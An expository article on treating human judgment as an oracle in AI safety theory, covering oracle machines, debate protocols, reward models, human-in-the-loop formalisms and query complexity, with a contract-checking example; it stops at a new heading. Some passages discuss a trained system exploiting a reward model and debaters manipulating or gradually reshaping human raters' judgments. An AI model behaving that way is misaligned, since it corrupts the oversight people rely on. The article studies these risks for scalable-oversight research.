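# Human feedback as an oracle: computability, query complexity and debate

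## What is an oracle machine, and how can a human judge be one?

An oracle machine is an abstract computer that can put questions to a black box, called the oracle, and use the answers without seeing how the oracle reaches them. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939 to study problems that no ordinary computer can solve. Since 2018, AI safety theorists have used it in models where the oracle is a person. In these models, an AI system carries out a long piece of work, and wherever the work depends on a matter of judgment, the right answer is whatever a human judge would say.

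The practical worry behind these models is that AI developers train their systems partly on human ratings of the output, but people cannot read all of it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too hard for them to check directly. Oracle machines are useful here because they make the human effort countable. If each judgment is one question to the oracle, the amount of supervision is the number of questions, and researchers can prove theorems about that number.

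### Turing machines

An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one extra part. Turing (1936) introduced the ordinary Turing machine in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* to define precisely what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. The machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. It can only write or erase a symbol, shift one square left or right, and change state. A table lists which of these actions it takes for each combination of state and scanned symbol.

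Turing's first example machine has four states, A, B, C and D, and prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 forever. In A it prints 0, moves right and goes to B. In B it moves right without printing and goes to C. In C it prints 1, moves right and goes to D. In D it moves right without printing and returns to A.

Turing argued that simple operations like these cover everything people do when they compute a number, and mathematicians now treat "computable" and "computable by a Turing machine" as the same thing. For theoretical purposes, a modern computer program is a very long table.

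He also showed that no Turing machine can determine, for every machine whose table it receives, whether that machine will print digits forever or get stuck.

### Turing's oracle

Three years later, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing considered a machine with outside help on problems like that one. He imagined "a kind of oracle" that could determine whether any given easily computed function equals zero for infinitely many numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, both open at the time, can be stated this way, and so can the claim that a given Turing machine prints digits for ever.

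An oracle machine works like an ordinary Turing machine until it enters one special state, for which its table of instructions has no row. A marked stretch of the tape then holds a question. The machine moves to one state if the true answer is yes and to another if it is no, and then follows its table as before. Turing declined to describe the oracle any further, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". It cannot be one because a machine that answered all such questions could be used to determine which machines print for ever, and he had shown in 1936 that no machine can do this.

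Turing reused his earlier argument to prove that oracle machines have limits too. If some oracle machine could tell, for every oracle machine, whether it prints digits for ever, one could go through all the oracle machines in order, keep the ones that do, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. One could then build a new oracle machine whose nth digit is the opposite of machine n's nth digit, printing 1 where that machine prints 0 and 0 where it prints 1. The new machine prints for ever, so it must be on the list, say as machine K. Its Kth digit would then be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. So no oracle machine can answer this question for all oracle machines, although the oracle can answer it for all ordinary ones.

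Later theorists dropped the restriction to number theory. In the modern definition, an oracle is any function O that takes a question, written as a string of l bits, and returns a single bit, yes or no. The machine M writes a question z on its tape and receives O(z) in one step, however hard O is to compute and even if it cannot be computed at all. This convention keeps the machine's own work separate from the work of producing the answers. M^O stands for M with its questions answered by O, and the same M may give different results with a different oracle.

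### Computing one problem from another

The American logician Emil Post took up the oracle machine, which Turing had presented "as a side issue", in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944). He used it to define in general what it means to solve one problem by means of another. Let A and B be two sets of whole numbers. To decide A is to answer correctly, for any number n, whether n belongs to A. A is computable from B, or Turing-reducible to B, if some oracle machine decides A whenever it receives correct answers to all its questions about B. Relative computability, the subject that grew out of this definition, is the study of what one can compute given the answers of a particular oracle.

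If A is reducible to B, then any method for deciding B also gives a method for deciding A, and any proof that A is undecidable also proves that B is. Post used reducibility to rank unsolvable problems against one another. Two problems have the same "degree of unsolvability" if each is reducible to the other, but for some pairs neither is reducible to the other.

The theory of oracle machines doesn't require anyone to have an actual oracle. In a footnote, Post called Turing's description picturesque and said he found "the 'if' of mathematics" more helpful for building a theory. That "if" matters a good deal when the oracle is a person, because a theorem about M^O describes what follows if the answers are the ones O would give. We have to establish separately that the person gives those answers.

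Post also distinguished several ways for a machine to use its oracle, some more restrictive than others. The most restrictive is the many-one reduction, in which the machine turns n into a single question about B and uses the oracle's answer as its answer about A. For example, the machine can find out whether n is odd by asking whether n + 1 is even. It may not change the oracle's answer in any way, even to turn a yes into a no.

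A truth-table reduction allows several questions. However, the machine must write all of them down before it receives any answer, together with a table that gives the verdict for every possible pattern of answers. With k questions the table has 2^k rows. To find out whether n and n + 2 are both prime, ask about each number separately, and enter "yes" only in the row where both answers are yes. (Primes need no oracle, of course. The example only shows the form.)

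In a Turing reduction, the machine can choose each question based on the answers so far, the way a doctor decides which test to order next. Post thought this was the most general notion of reducibility possible, but it was also the hardest to prove things about. He constructed unsolvable problems that are strictly easier, under truth-table reductions, than the hardest problem in the class he was studying. He was "completely on the fence" about whether the class contains any such problem under Turing reductions. Others proved in the 1950s that it does.

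A machine can save many questions by choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Suppose a machine asks at most 20 yes-or-no questions per run in this way. Across all its possible runs, it might ask as many as 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 different questions, and the obvious way to convert it into a truth-table reduction is to ask all of them at the outset. The increase doesn't matter to a logician who cares only about what is computable, but it does matter to someone paying human judges by the hour.

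### A person as the black box

The idea that a person could supply a step missing from a machine's table is nearly as old as the Turing machine. Turing's 1936 paper briefly mentioned "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. The essay *Alan Turing* describes both these and the oracle machines of 1939 as only partly mechanical. It also mentions a reading on which the oracle is related to human "intuition", a mathematician's ability to see that a statement is true when a given set of formal rules cannot prove it.

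*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as an oracle O. The machine M represents a set of rules and instructions in ordinary language, and O(z) is what a person would answer to question z. O can also cover anything else the system has to find out by asking or looking, such as the results of a web search or a sensor reading.

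One of their examples is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. M is the set of instructions for the review, which are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run a particular statistical analysis. M can calculate the statistics, but deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw takes judgment, so M queries O at that step.

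This setup has become standard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the same translation, in which M is a plan in natural language and each query asks a human to judge one question. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on AI debate treats human judgment as a black-box oracle.

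Unlike Turing's oracle, the judgment oracle need not be uncomputable. If questions have a fixed length of l bits, there are 2^l of them, and a large enough lookup table would hold a person's answer to each. No one could compile such a table (for l = 1,000 it would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe), but the answers in it are still computable in Turing's sense. The theory does keep Turing's restriction on access. M gets answers one at a time and has no formula for human judgment that it could analyse or use to take short cuts.

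The other difference is in what makes an answer right. Turing's oracle reported facts that held independently of it, since a given machine either prints for ever or does not. In the basic version of the human model, O's answers are correct by definition. This is reasonable for a question such as whether a contract is clearly worded, but less so for questions that people often get wrong. To model a judge who errs, theorists have to alter this definition.

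The word "oracle" is also used in AI safety with a nearly opposite meaning. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) is about "oracle AI", meaning an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. People query an oracle AI as a black box, whereas a judgment oracle is a person whom the AI's procedure queries as a black box. The 2012 paper examines ways of controlling an oracle AI because such a system, although perhaps safer than an unrestricted one, could still be dangerous. In the judgment-oracle model, the oracle is the only party whose answers everyone accepts, and whoever queries it is distrusted.

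### A contract of N clauses

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses legal drafting as its motivating example. Suppose an AI has drafted a very long contract. Every passage has to be right, since even misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Human judgment determines what counts as right, and in the worst case that judgment comes from an actual court. But having experts read the whole document to produce one rating for one training example would be far too expensive.

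To turn this into an oracle machine, let the contract x have N clauses, and stipulate that it is acceptable only if a person would find every clause sound. Let z₁ be the question "Is clause 1 sound?", and so on up to z_N. The machine M is then a short list of instructions:

1. Take the first clause.
2. Ask the judge whether the clause is sound.
3. If the answer is no, reject the contract and stop.
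4. If the answer is yes, go on to the next clause and return to step 2. If there are no clauses left, accept the contract.

Its verdict is the logical AND of N answers, which is yes when all of them are yes and no otherwise:

M^O(x) = O(z₁) AND O(z₂) AND … AND O(z_N)

In Post's terms, this is a truth-table reduction. The questions are known from the start, and exactly one of the table's 2^N rows leads to acceptance. Stopping at the first "no" saves some effort on bad contracts, but good ones always require all N questions. At three minutes a clause, a sound contract of 1,000 clauses takes the judge 50 hours.

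The limit of l bits on the length of a question rules out a many-one reduction that asks the judge whether the whole contract is sound. The model would count that question as a single step, although the judge would have to read the whole contract to answer it. If l is large enough for a clause and the definitions it relies on, but much too small for the whole contract, then the number of queries is a fair measure of how much the judge has to read.

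A slightly more realistic contract would call for a Turing reduction. Suppose clause 40 is "subject to the exceptions in Schedule C". M would first ask the judge whether the clause is sound whatever the exceptions are, and would ask about Schedule C only if the answer was no.

Two clauses can each be sound and still contradict each other, and a machine that asks about one clause at a time will not detect the contradiction. Asking about every pair of clauses as well would require 499,500 more questions for N = 1,000. The example avoids this problem by stipulating that a contract is acceptable if each of its clauses is sound, which is a fairly generous idealization of real contracts.

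Combining answers with AND also means that a single mistaken "no" leads to the rejection of a good contract. Li and colleagues use the term aggregator for the rule that turns answers about the parts into an answer about the whole. AND is their simplest case, and it fits arguments whose conclusion holds if every supporting claim does. Their other example is majority vote, where a claim about a field of research holds if most of the published papers support it.

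### Complexity classes and interactive proofs

The theorems about judgment oracles come from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the length n of the input. A machine runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible" and usually contrast it with exponential time, such as 2^n steps. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30.

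NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may be far harder than checking it. If the checking machine may query an oracle O, the class becomes NP^O. One problem in NP^O is whether there is a contract of at most N clauses that gives the client what she asked for and that a person would find sound throughout. The draft contract is the proof, and the machine M above, with a question or two added about the client's wishes, checks it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems of this type arguably the most important for safety, because they cover the case where an AI proposes a plan and then argues at length that the plan will work.

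PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of tape, even if it takes exponential time. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof and the time needed to check it may be exponential in n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) cover NP and NEXP with one definition. A problem belongs to NTIME^O(T) if its "yes" instances are exactly those with a proof of length at most T that a machine with access to O can verify in time T. This class is NP^O when T is polynomial and NEXP^O when T is exponential. Without an oracle, NP is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in NEXP.

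In all these definitions, the proof stays fixed while someone checks it. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power instead exchanges messages with a powerful prover it has no reason to trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. A good protocol is complete, meaning that the verifier accepts a true claim if the prover is honest, and sound, meaning that the verifier rejects a false claim whatever the prover says. Both properties are needed, since a verifier could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim. When the protocol involves chance, the verifier need only accept true claims with probability at least c and false ones with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict then makes the probability of error as small as desired.

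Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation in PSPACE by questioning a single prover of unlimited power, a result known as IP = PSPACE. The theorem can fail when a black-box oracle is involved, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use debate, in which two provers argue against each other in front of the verifier.

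## Does the oracle model describe training on human feedback?

In training on human feedback, people judge some of an AI system's outputs, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more outputs like the ones those people approve of. In the debate model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the two debaters and the verifier can all query the same judgment oracle O, but in an actual training run only the verifier's queries reach a person. The claim that debate saves human effort depends on this difference between the verifier's queries and the debaters' queries.

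### Who answers the queries

Suppose two pretrained language models debate a contract of 1,000 clauses. Model A argues that the contract is acceptable, and model B argues that it is not. To make its case, A has to work out whether each clause is sound, which takes 1,000 queries to O in the formal model. During training, A predicts how a person would answer these queries instead of asking one, using what it learned about human judgment in pretraining and earlier debates. B does the same. At the end, the verifier queries O, and a human rater answers this query. The answer determines which model wins, and the developer updates both models to make them better at winning.

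Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. No human could have told AlphaZero which moves to make, but it is easy to check who won a finished game. In debate, the rater's answer to a short question has to determine who won.

On this reading, the number of verifier queries measures how much human work training requires, regardless of how much work A and B do between queries. The theorems bound the number of queries per debate but not the number of debates needed for training. If the verifier makes one query per debate and training takes 10,000 debates, then at three minutes per query raters would work 500 hours. Reading every contract clause by clause would take 500,000 hours. Whether 10,000 debates would be enough is an empirical question.

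After training, when the system is in use ("inference"), the two models still debate, but no human takes part. The user trusts A's output unless B points out a flaw. At this stage, O exists only as the models' predictions of it.

Those predictions have to be very accurate. In the formal model, the debaters get O's answers without error. Suppose instead that a debater predicts the rater correctly on 99.9% of clauses, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets all 1,000 clauses right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. So an honest debater that writes down all its predictions will usually include at least one that a rater would contradict, and one may be enough to lose the debate.

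### Where a reward model fits

The usual recipe for training on human feedback has another component, the reward model. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a model r that gives every response a score, such that the probability of a rater preferring response a to response b is close to

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The main model then trains against r, which can score millions of responses without anyone reading them.

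The raters' comparisons fit the definition of an oracle well enough. The question z is the prompt and the two responses, and the one-bit answer indicates which response the rater prefers. The reward model is a learned approximation of O, so we can write it as Ô.

Debaters can use Ô to predict human answers, which they need to do anyway. This doesn't change the theory, because the verifier still asks a real person. Ô can also replace the human rater. The verifier then queries Ô, and the only human judgments needed are the comparisons used to fit it, which the developer collects once.

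The second arrangement takes much less human time. The theorems hold for any oracle, so they still hold with Ô in place of O, but they then prove only that the honest debater wins *according to the reward model*. If Ô gives a high score to a clause that every lawyer would strike out, a debater who defends the clause counts as honest. Ô is also no longer a black box, since the developer owns its parameters, and a training process that searches hard for high scores may find responses that Ô rates highly and no human rater would. A developer could check Ô by sending a sample of the verifier's questions to real people, but would then have to count their time again.

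Ordinary reward modeling also departs from the oracle model, with or without debate, because the rater judges a finished response as a whole. For a long contract, the question z is therefore far longer than the limit of l bits. On this point, the oracle model is closer to how developers would like to collect feedback on long outputs than to how they usually collect it.

### People inside a running system

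Debate, as described so far, involves people only during training. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies oracle machines to the opposite case, where a person takes part while a finished system is running, and does not cover human input during training.

In their account, the developer builds the oracle machine, and the person supplies the function that answers its questions. The person may also write an emergency-stop symbol, which halts the machine with no output. Their account classifies systems by the number of "real" queries. A query is real if different answers leave different sets of possible outputs. In the contract machine, the question about clause 7 is real because a "no" leaves rejection as the only possible verdict, while a "yes" leaves both verdicts possible. If the developer had programmed the machine to ignore the reply, the query would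 not be real, even if the judge had thought carefully about it.

Systems with no real queries are "trivial monitoring". Such a system computes a total function, which has an output for every input, and the person can stop the system but cannot change its output. An example is a route planner that shows the driver a single route to accept or reject. Chiodo and colleagues expect such systems to fail because of fatigue, lack of courage to press stop, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The employee at the wheel had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time.

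An "endpoint action" has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. This is a many-one reduction. The route planner now offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. The result depends on a single exchange, so a confusing display or too little time to respond can ruin it. At Notre-Dame Cathedral in April 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty, on his third day in the job, phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

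An "involved interaction" is a Turing reduction, with more than one real query and often no limit set in advance. The driver tells the planner that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and who is coming along, choosing each question based on her earlier answers. It may suggest the train, or a date closer to the sibling's birthday. The failures here are subtler. People tire over a long session, small biases accumulate, and many exchanges can make people seem in control even when their answers barely affect the output.

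Chiodo and colleagues favor involved interaction where possible, because it lets a given person help solve more problems and because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. Their evidence is weaker than their argument, since none of the three incidents they describe in detail (the Uber crash, the Notre-Dame fire and a security failure at a Melbourne stadium) was an involved interaction. The incidents show only the weaknesses of the alternatives.

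The paper acknowledges that the count of real queries is also a rough measure. Suppose a machine has to guess a number n that is the sum of two unknown whole numbers, m and k. It asks whether m is even, and then whether k is even. The first answer rules out no value of n, so the first query isn't real. The second query is real because, together with the first, it settles whether n is even. The count is therefore one, although neither answer would have been useful alone.

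Rating finished outputs has the form of an endpoint action, and so does a debate that ends with one question to a rater. Chiodo and colleagues would presumably want more questions, whereas debate is designed to ask fewer. They disagree less than it may seem, because debate adds a check on the steps the person isn't asked about. In a system with one AI and one person, those steps go unexamined. In a debate, an opponent has examined them and stands to gain by exposing any flaws. Asking few questions is therefore reassuring only if the opponent is good at finding and exposing flaws.

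The reductions do not describe the quality of the oracle's answers. A rater who approves everything is still a valid oracle, because "always yes" is a function. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a similar situation in a legal case about SCHUFA, a company that sells credit scores to banks. Bank staff formally decided each loan, but the banks relied so heavily on the scores that in 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring itself as an automated decision.

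Complexity models that include a person are older than AI debate. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) proposed the human-assisted Turing machine to classify problems by how much human effort and how much machine effort they take. Yampolskiy describes its variants in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. In the simplest, the human is an oracle that decides a certain set of yes-or-no problems in constant time. The others specify, for each problem, the time the human needs as a function of the question's length, the probability that the answer is correct, or a utility that reflects how people do better when paid. The 2023 debate model keeps the constant time and adds random answers in one version, but it does not include payment.

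### The reverse model, where the person queries the AI

The 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, presents a model with the roles swapped. The human, H, is a polynomial-time algorithm that can query the AI, M, during training. The model generalizes an assumption from the original 2018 work on debate.

A training proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy such that any M that performs optimally in training, given that strategy, solves the problem correctly. It is enough for H to know that M is optimal, even if H cannot check M's answer, but optimality is a strong assumption to make about a trained model.

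This lets a limited human get correct answers to problems far beyond H's own reach. In imitative amplification, for example, M learns to imitate the answers that H gives when H can consult M. Suppose the task is to find out what some Turing machine will output after 2^n steps. H could never follow the whole run. A commenter on the post sketched how H could manage anyway:

1. H accepts questions of the form "What is in square x at time t?" and "Where is the head at time t?" Even when t is close to 2^n, it takes only about n binary digits to write down, so H can read the question.
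2. If t = 0, H looks at the starting tape and answers.
3. Otherwise H asks M a few questions of the same form about time t − 1, applies one row of the machine's table, and answers.

If M imitates H perfectly, its answers are correct at time 0, hence at time 1, and so on to the end of the run. H does only a small amount of work on any one question.

With this kind of argument Hubinger raised several entries on the original list. The follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, gives the revised version:

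| Class | Problems it contains | Training proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | imitation of a human |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | debate |
| EXP | solvable in exponential time | market making; imitative amplification with weak HCH; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modeling |
| NEXP | "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs | debate with cross-examination |
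| R | solvable by some Turing machine, with no limit on time | imitative amplification with strong HCH; market making with pointers |

HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from copies of that person, who have copies to help them, and so on. In weak HCH they exchange ordinary text. In strong HCH they can also pass pointers to texts too long for anyone to read, and look up only the part they need. With pointers, H can carry out one step of a Turing machine without copying its tape, which removes the limit on the tape's length. In market making, one model predicts what H will conclude, and a second model shows H arguments that change the prediction. Approval-based amplification trains M on H's approval, and recursive reward modeling fits a reward model to H's evaluations. In both, H can consult M. Cross-examination means questioning separate copies of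 a debater that cannot see one another's answers. All the entries in the table are lower bounds, so a proposal may be more powerful than its entry shows.

Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected to treating a person as a polynomial-time algorithm. No human can sort a list of arbitrary length or multiply a trillion numbers together, though both tasks are in P. People can also solve small instances of problems that are thought to lie outside P. One commenter pointed out that complexity classes limit how effort grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have a fixed amount of time and attention. Another noted that membership in P guarantees only that a fast algorithm exists, not that anybody knows it. For example, a program that already contains a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can print it in constant time.

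Hubinger replied that the proofs are best read as something like analogies, useful for comparing how powerful the proposals are in theory. That seems right, so the table supports the claim that pointers add power to amplification, but not the claim that human raters could supervise an AI on every problem in EXP.

This objection applies only partly to the oracle model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The judge never has to sort anything, and the model assumes only that a person can answer questions of at most l bits. It also allows a person's answers to give M information that it couldn't have computed alone, which Hubinger's model leaves out. If H is a polynomial-time algorithm, a sufficiently powerful M with access to the algorithm can run it and compute H's answers itself. With O as a black box, M can get the answers only by querying O or by predicting what a person would say. The black box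 is much closer to the real situation when the question is whether a clause is fair.

### Every record of answers is a finite table

Any record of human feedback is computable, however erratic the people who gave it, because a finite lookup table can hold their answers. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) similarly proves that even an oracle machine that can solve the halting problem cannot tell a human contestant from a finite automaton, a device with a fixed, finite memory. This is because, after any number of questions, some finite automaton would have given the same answers.

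Post's degrees of unsolvability are of little use here. If each clause has a maximum length, there are only finitely many contracts of up to 1,000 clauses, so a machine with a built-in table of the right answers can decide which are acceptable without using the oracle. Acceptability is therefore computable from judgments about clauses, but also from any other oracle, including one unrelated to contracts.

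In the Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that a finite lookup table could do this if the conversation's length is limited. Any fundamental obstacle to passing must therefore lie outside computability theory. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and Aaronson thinks the interesting question is whether some other method needs only polynomial growth.

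Theorems about judgment oracles likewise get their content from limits on queries and time. They concern procedures that work for every O, so nobody can build the right table in beforehand, and whoever runs the procedure has to ask a question to learn each entry. Even for 20-bit questions, the table has 1,048,576 entries. After a developer has collected answers to 10,000 different questions, 2^1,038,576 functions still agree with all of them. A reward model that fits the data perfectly is one of these functions. All of them are computable, so computability gives no reason to prefer the one that matches what people would have said.

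Complexity theory is open to the same objection as computability theory, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit and no judge will ever face an unlimited supply of clauses. Aaronson considers a version of this objection about conversations. It applies to results that only name a complexity class. "Polynomially many questions" could mean n^50, which is far too many when n = 1,000. An explicit bound such as "at most N questions" is informative at N = 1,000, and a bound that stays constant as N grows is more informative still if the constant is small.

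### A person is not a fixed function

In the model, O(z) depends only on z. Versions with random answers relax this only slightly, since they still fix the probabilities for each question. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), every query gets an independent answer, even if it repeats an earlier one word for word. But a real rater who gets the same question twice in ten minutes will remember her first answer.

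Chiodo and colleagues argue that an oracle model needs no assumptions about how people behave. They call the human's function fixed only in the sense that the developer has little or no influence over it and must work with whatever answers it gives. The model allows for a person who flips a coin each morning to choose a moral outlook for the day. If someone later answers the same question differently, one can treat the time of asking as part of the question. The paper cites research finding that radiologists read prostate scans more pessimistically as the day goes on.

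This suggests a general repair, which is to replace O(z) with O′(z, c), where c describes the circumstances in which the person answers. If c is detailed enough, almost any pattern of answers becomes a function of z and c. How much this helps depends on what c includes.

Dependence on context is the easiest case. Whether a clause is sound may depend on the definitions in the contract and on the country whose law applies. The question can include both, as long as they fit within l bits. It can also specify who is answering. Yampolskiy distinguishes an oracle that combines the abilities of all human minds from one that gives their average decision, and the two would judge many clauses differently. Once c includes the rater, the oracle model applies again, but somebody still has to choose whose answers count, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

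Fatigue is a little harder to handle. O′ is well defined if c includes the hour and the number of questions the rater has already answered, but the verdict on a contract may then depend on whether the rater saw clause 300 before or after lunch. The developer wants a rested rater's answer, so it makes sense to fix c at "rested" and organize the work so that raters are rested. This is easier with debate, because each person answers so few questions.

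Learning is a more serious problem for the model. A judge who reads a contract from the beginning interprets clause 1,000 in light of the other 999, and may have noticed that the drafter uses "promptly" in an odd way. We want the answer she would give after reading everything, but she may give a different one if a debate sends her only clause 1,000. We could include the history in c. Before the kth question, the history consists of k − 1 questions of l bits each and their one-bit answers, or (k − 1)(l + 1) bits in all. With l = 10,000, that is about ten million bits for clause 1,000, which covers the rest of the contract. The enlarged question is well defined, but the judge has to read everything to answer it, so we lose the reduction in reading that motivated the model. A short summary of the history might be enough, but someone has to write it, and if a debater does, its accuracy can also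 be disputed.

People also keep learning after training ends. Suppose a court rules next year that a common liability clause is void. Lawyers will change their answers, but the trained debaters will still predict the old ones. Adding the date to the question makes O′ formally correct, but the debaters have no data about the new dates and nobody is asking humans any more. Correcting the predictions would require new human answers, or at least news of the ruling.

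Adding more context to the question does not solve the problem of debaters influencing raters. Suppose a debater finds a way of wording questions that makes raters say yes to unsound clauses. If we include the wording in the question, O′ is again a function. But the oracle's answers are correct by definition in the basic model, so any answer the debater can talk the rater into is correct. To call this manipulation, we need some standard other than the rater's actual answer, such as what the rater would have said after hearing a neutral description of the clause. We can use such a standard as O, but then the theorems about queries to O do not cover the answers that raters give under persuasion. Some of these answers will be systematically wrong, so we need a different theory for them.

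Slower influence is a problem for the theorems because they fix O first and then guarantee that no strategy the dishonest debater chooses will succeed. If months of reading AI-written arguments change what raters consider a sound clause, the debaters' strategy has helped to determine O. Training on human feedback also strains the assumption of Chiodo and colleagues that the developer has hardly any influence on the person's answers. The developer writes the raters' instructions and designs their screen, and the developer's models write much of what they read at work. Bringing in new raters who haven't seen the models' earlier arguments would limit this kind of influence, but only while such people are available.

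## How many judgments are needed when no AI helps the judge?

Suppose a checker works alone with the judge, and nobody points out where the problems in a contract might be. The checker learns about the clauses only from the judge's answers. The query complexity of the problem is the smallest number of questions that is enough to guarantee the right verdict.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a chart of everything a checker might do. The top node holds the checker's first question. One branch leads to the question it asks after a yes, another to the question it asks after a no, and so on down to the leaves, which hold the verdicts. For any contract, the judge's answers determine one path from the top to a leaf. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Complexity Theory*, define the cost of a tree on an input as the number of bits of the input that it examines. Here, the cost is the number of clauses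 the judge rules on and does not include the checker's own calculations.

Their example is a majority vote among three bits. A tree for it can query the first two bits, stop if they agree, and otherwise query the third, so it makes two queries on some inputs and three on others. Theorists usually consider the worst case, so the deterministic query complexity of a function is the number of queries the best tree makes on its worst input. For this majority vote, that number is three.

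For the contract, no tree does better than asking about every clause. If a checker accepted a contract of N sound clauses after fewer than N questions, it would have skipped at least one clause, say clause j. If clause j were then replaced with one that the judge would reject, and the rest left alone, the checker would ask the same questions, get the same answers and accept again. But the new contract is unacceptable, so the checker would be wrong. No checker that is always right can therefore reduce the 50 hours that the judge spends on a sound contract of 1,000 clauses.

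The proof requires that each clause could be bad while all the others are sound. If clause 13 repeats clause 12, the checker can skip one of them.

One "no" is enough to show that a contract is bad, but it is hard to know which clause to ask about. An AI opponent can save the judge work by pointing to that clause.

### What randomness changes

A randomized checker tosses coins to decide what to ask. Formally, it is a probability distribution over decision trees, and it is usually required to give the right verdict on every input with probability at least 2/3. According to *A Framework for Ruling Out Quantum Speedups* (2026), changing the permitted error from 1/3 to any other constant below 1/2 changes the number of queries by at most a constant factor.

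Randomness saves at most half the work on the contract. Suppose a checker asks at most q questions and accepts an all-sound contract with probability at least 2/3. Spoil one clause, chosen uniformly at random. In any run where the checker would have accepted the sound contract, there is a chance of at least 1 − q/N that it doesn't ask about the spoiled clause, and then it accepts the spoiled contract too. It therefore accepts a bad contract with probability at least

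(2/3)(1 − q/N)

This must not exceed 1/3, so q has to be at least N/2, or 500 questions for 1,000 clauses. 500 is also enough if the checker asks about a random half of the clauses, rejects if any is unsound, and otherwise accepts with probability 2/3. An error of 1/3 is too high for a real contract. If we allow only 1%, the same calculation gives 990 questions.

Theorists usually state this result for the OR function, which asks whether at least one of k bits is a 1. Here, a 1 marks an unsound clause. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) reports that on a suitably hard distribution of inputs, a randomized algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to k, and that reading the bits in order until a 1 turns up is optimal. Yet these queries reveal only about log k bits of information. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, at most one of them unsound. There are 1,001 possibilities,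 so all the judge's answers together carry at most log₂ 1,001 bits, just under ten. The judge's 50 hours of work yield so little information because nearly every answer is the expected "yes".

Random sampling is far more useful when many clauses are unsound. If at least 5% are, a random sample of 59 has a more than 95% chance of including an unsound one, whether the contract has 1,000 clauses or a million. This helps an auditor who can tolerate a few unsound clauses, but our contract is unacceptable if even one is unsound.

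### What structure saves

Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 drafts of a liability clause, each short enough to fit in one question, and wants to know which ones the judge would find sound. The drafts are ordered from worst to best, so if one is sound, all later ones are too, and the checker only needs to find the first sound draft. It starts by asking the judge about draft 500. If that draft is sound, the first sound draft is number 500 or earlier. Otherwise, it is later or doesn't exist. Each answer roughly halves the remaining possibilities. There are 1,001 possibilities at the start, including the case where no draft is sound, so ten answers are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. Nine are too few, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.

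If the drafts are in no particular order, any combination of them could be sound, so the checker has to ask about all 1,000. Even finding one sound draft can take 1,000 questions, because the only sound one may be the last it tries.

The ordered drafts and the contract with at most one bad clause both have 1,001 possibilities. But an answer about a draft can rule out half of them, while a "yes" about a clause rules out only one. Binary search would work on the contract too if the judge could say whether clauses 1 to 500 were all sound, but that question would exceed the limit of l bits.

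The saving also depends on the judge not having to produce the order. Sorting the 1,000 drafts by comparing two at a time takes at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons in the worst case, because there are 1,000! possible orders and each comparison has two outcomes. Asking about each draft separately would take only 1,000 judgments. An AI could sort the drafts without the judge, but if it places an unsound draft among the good ones, binary search may never reach that draft, and the checker will then report it as sound.

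### Learning what the judge would say

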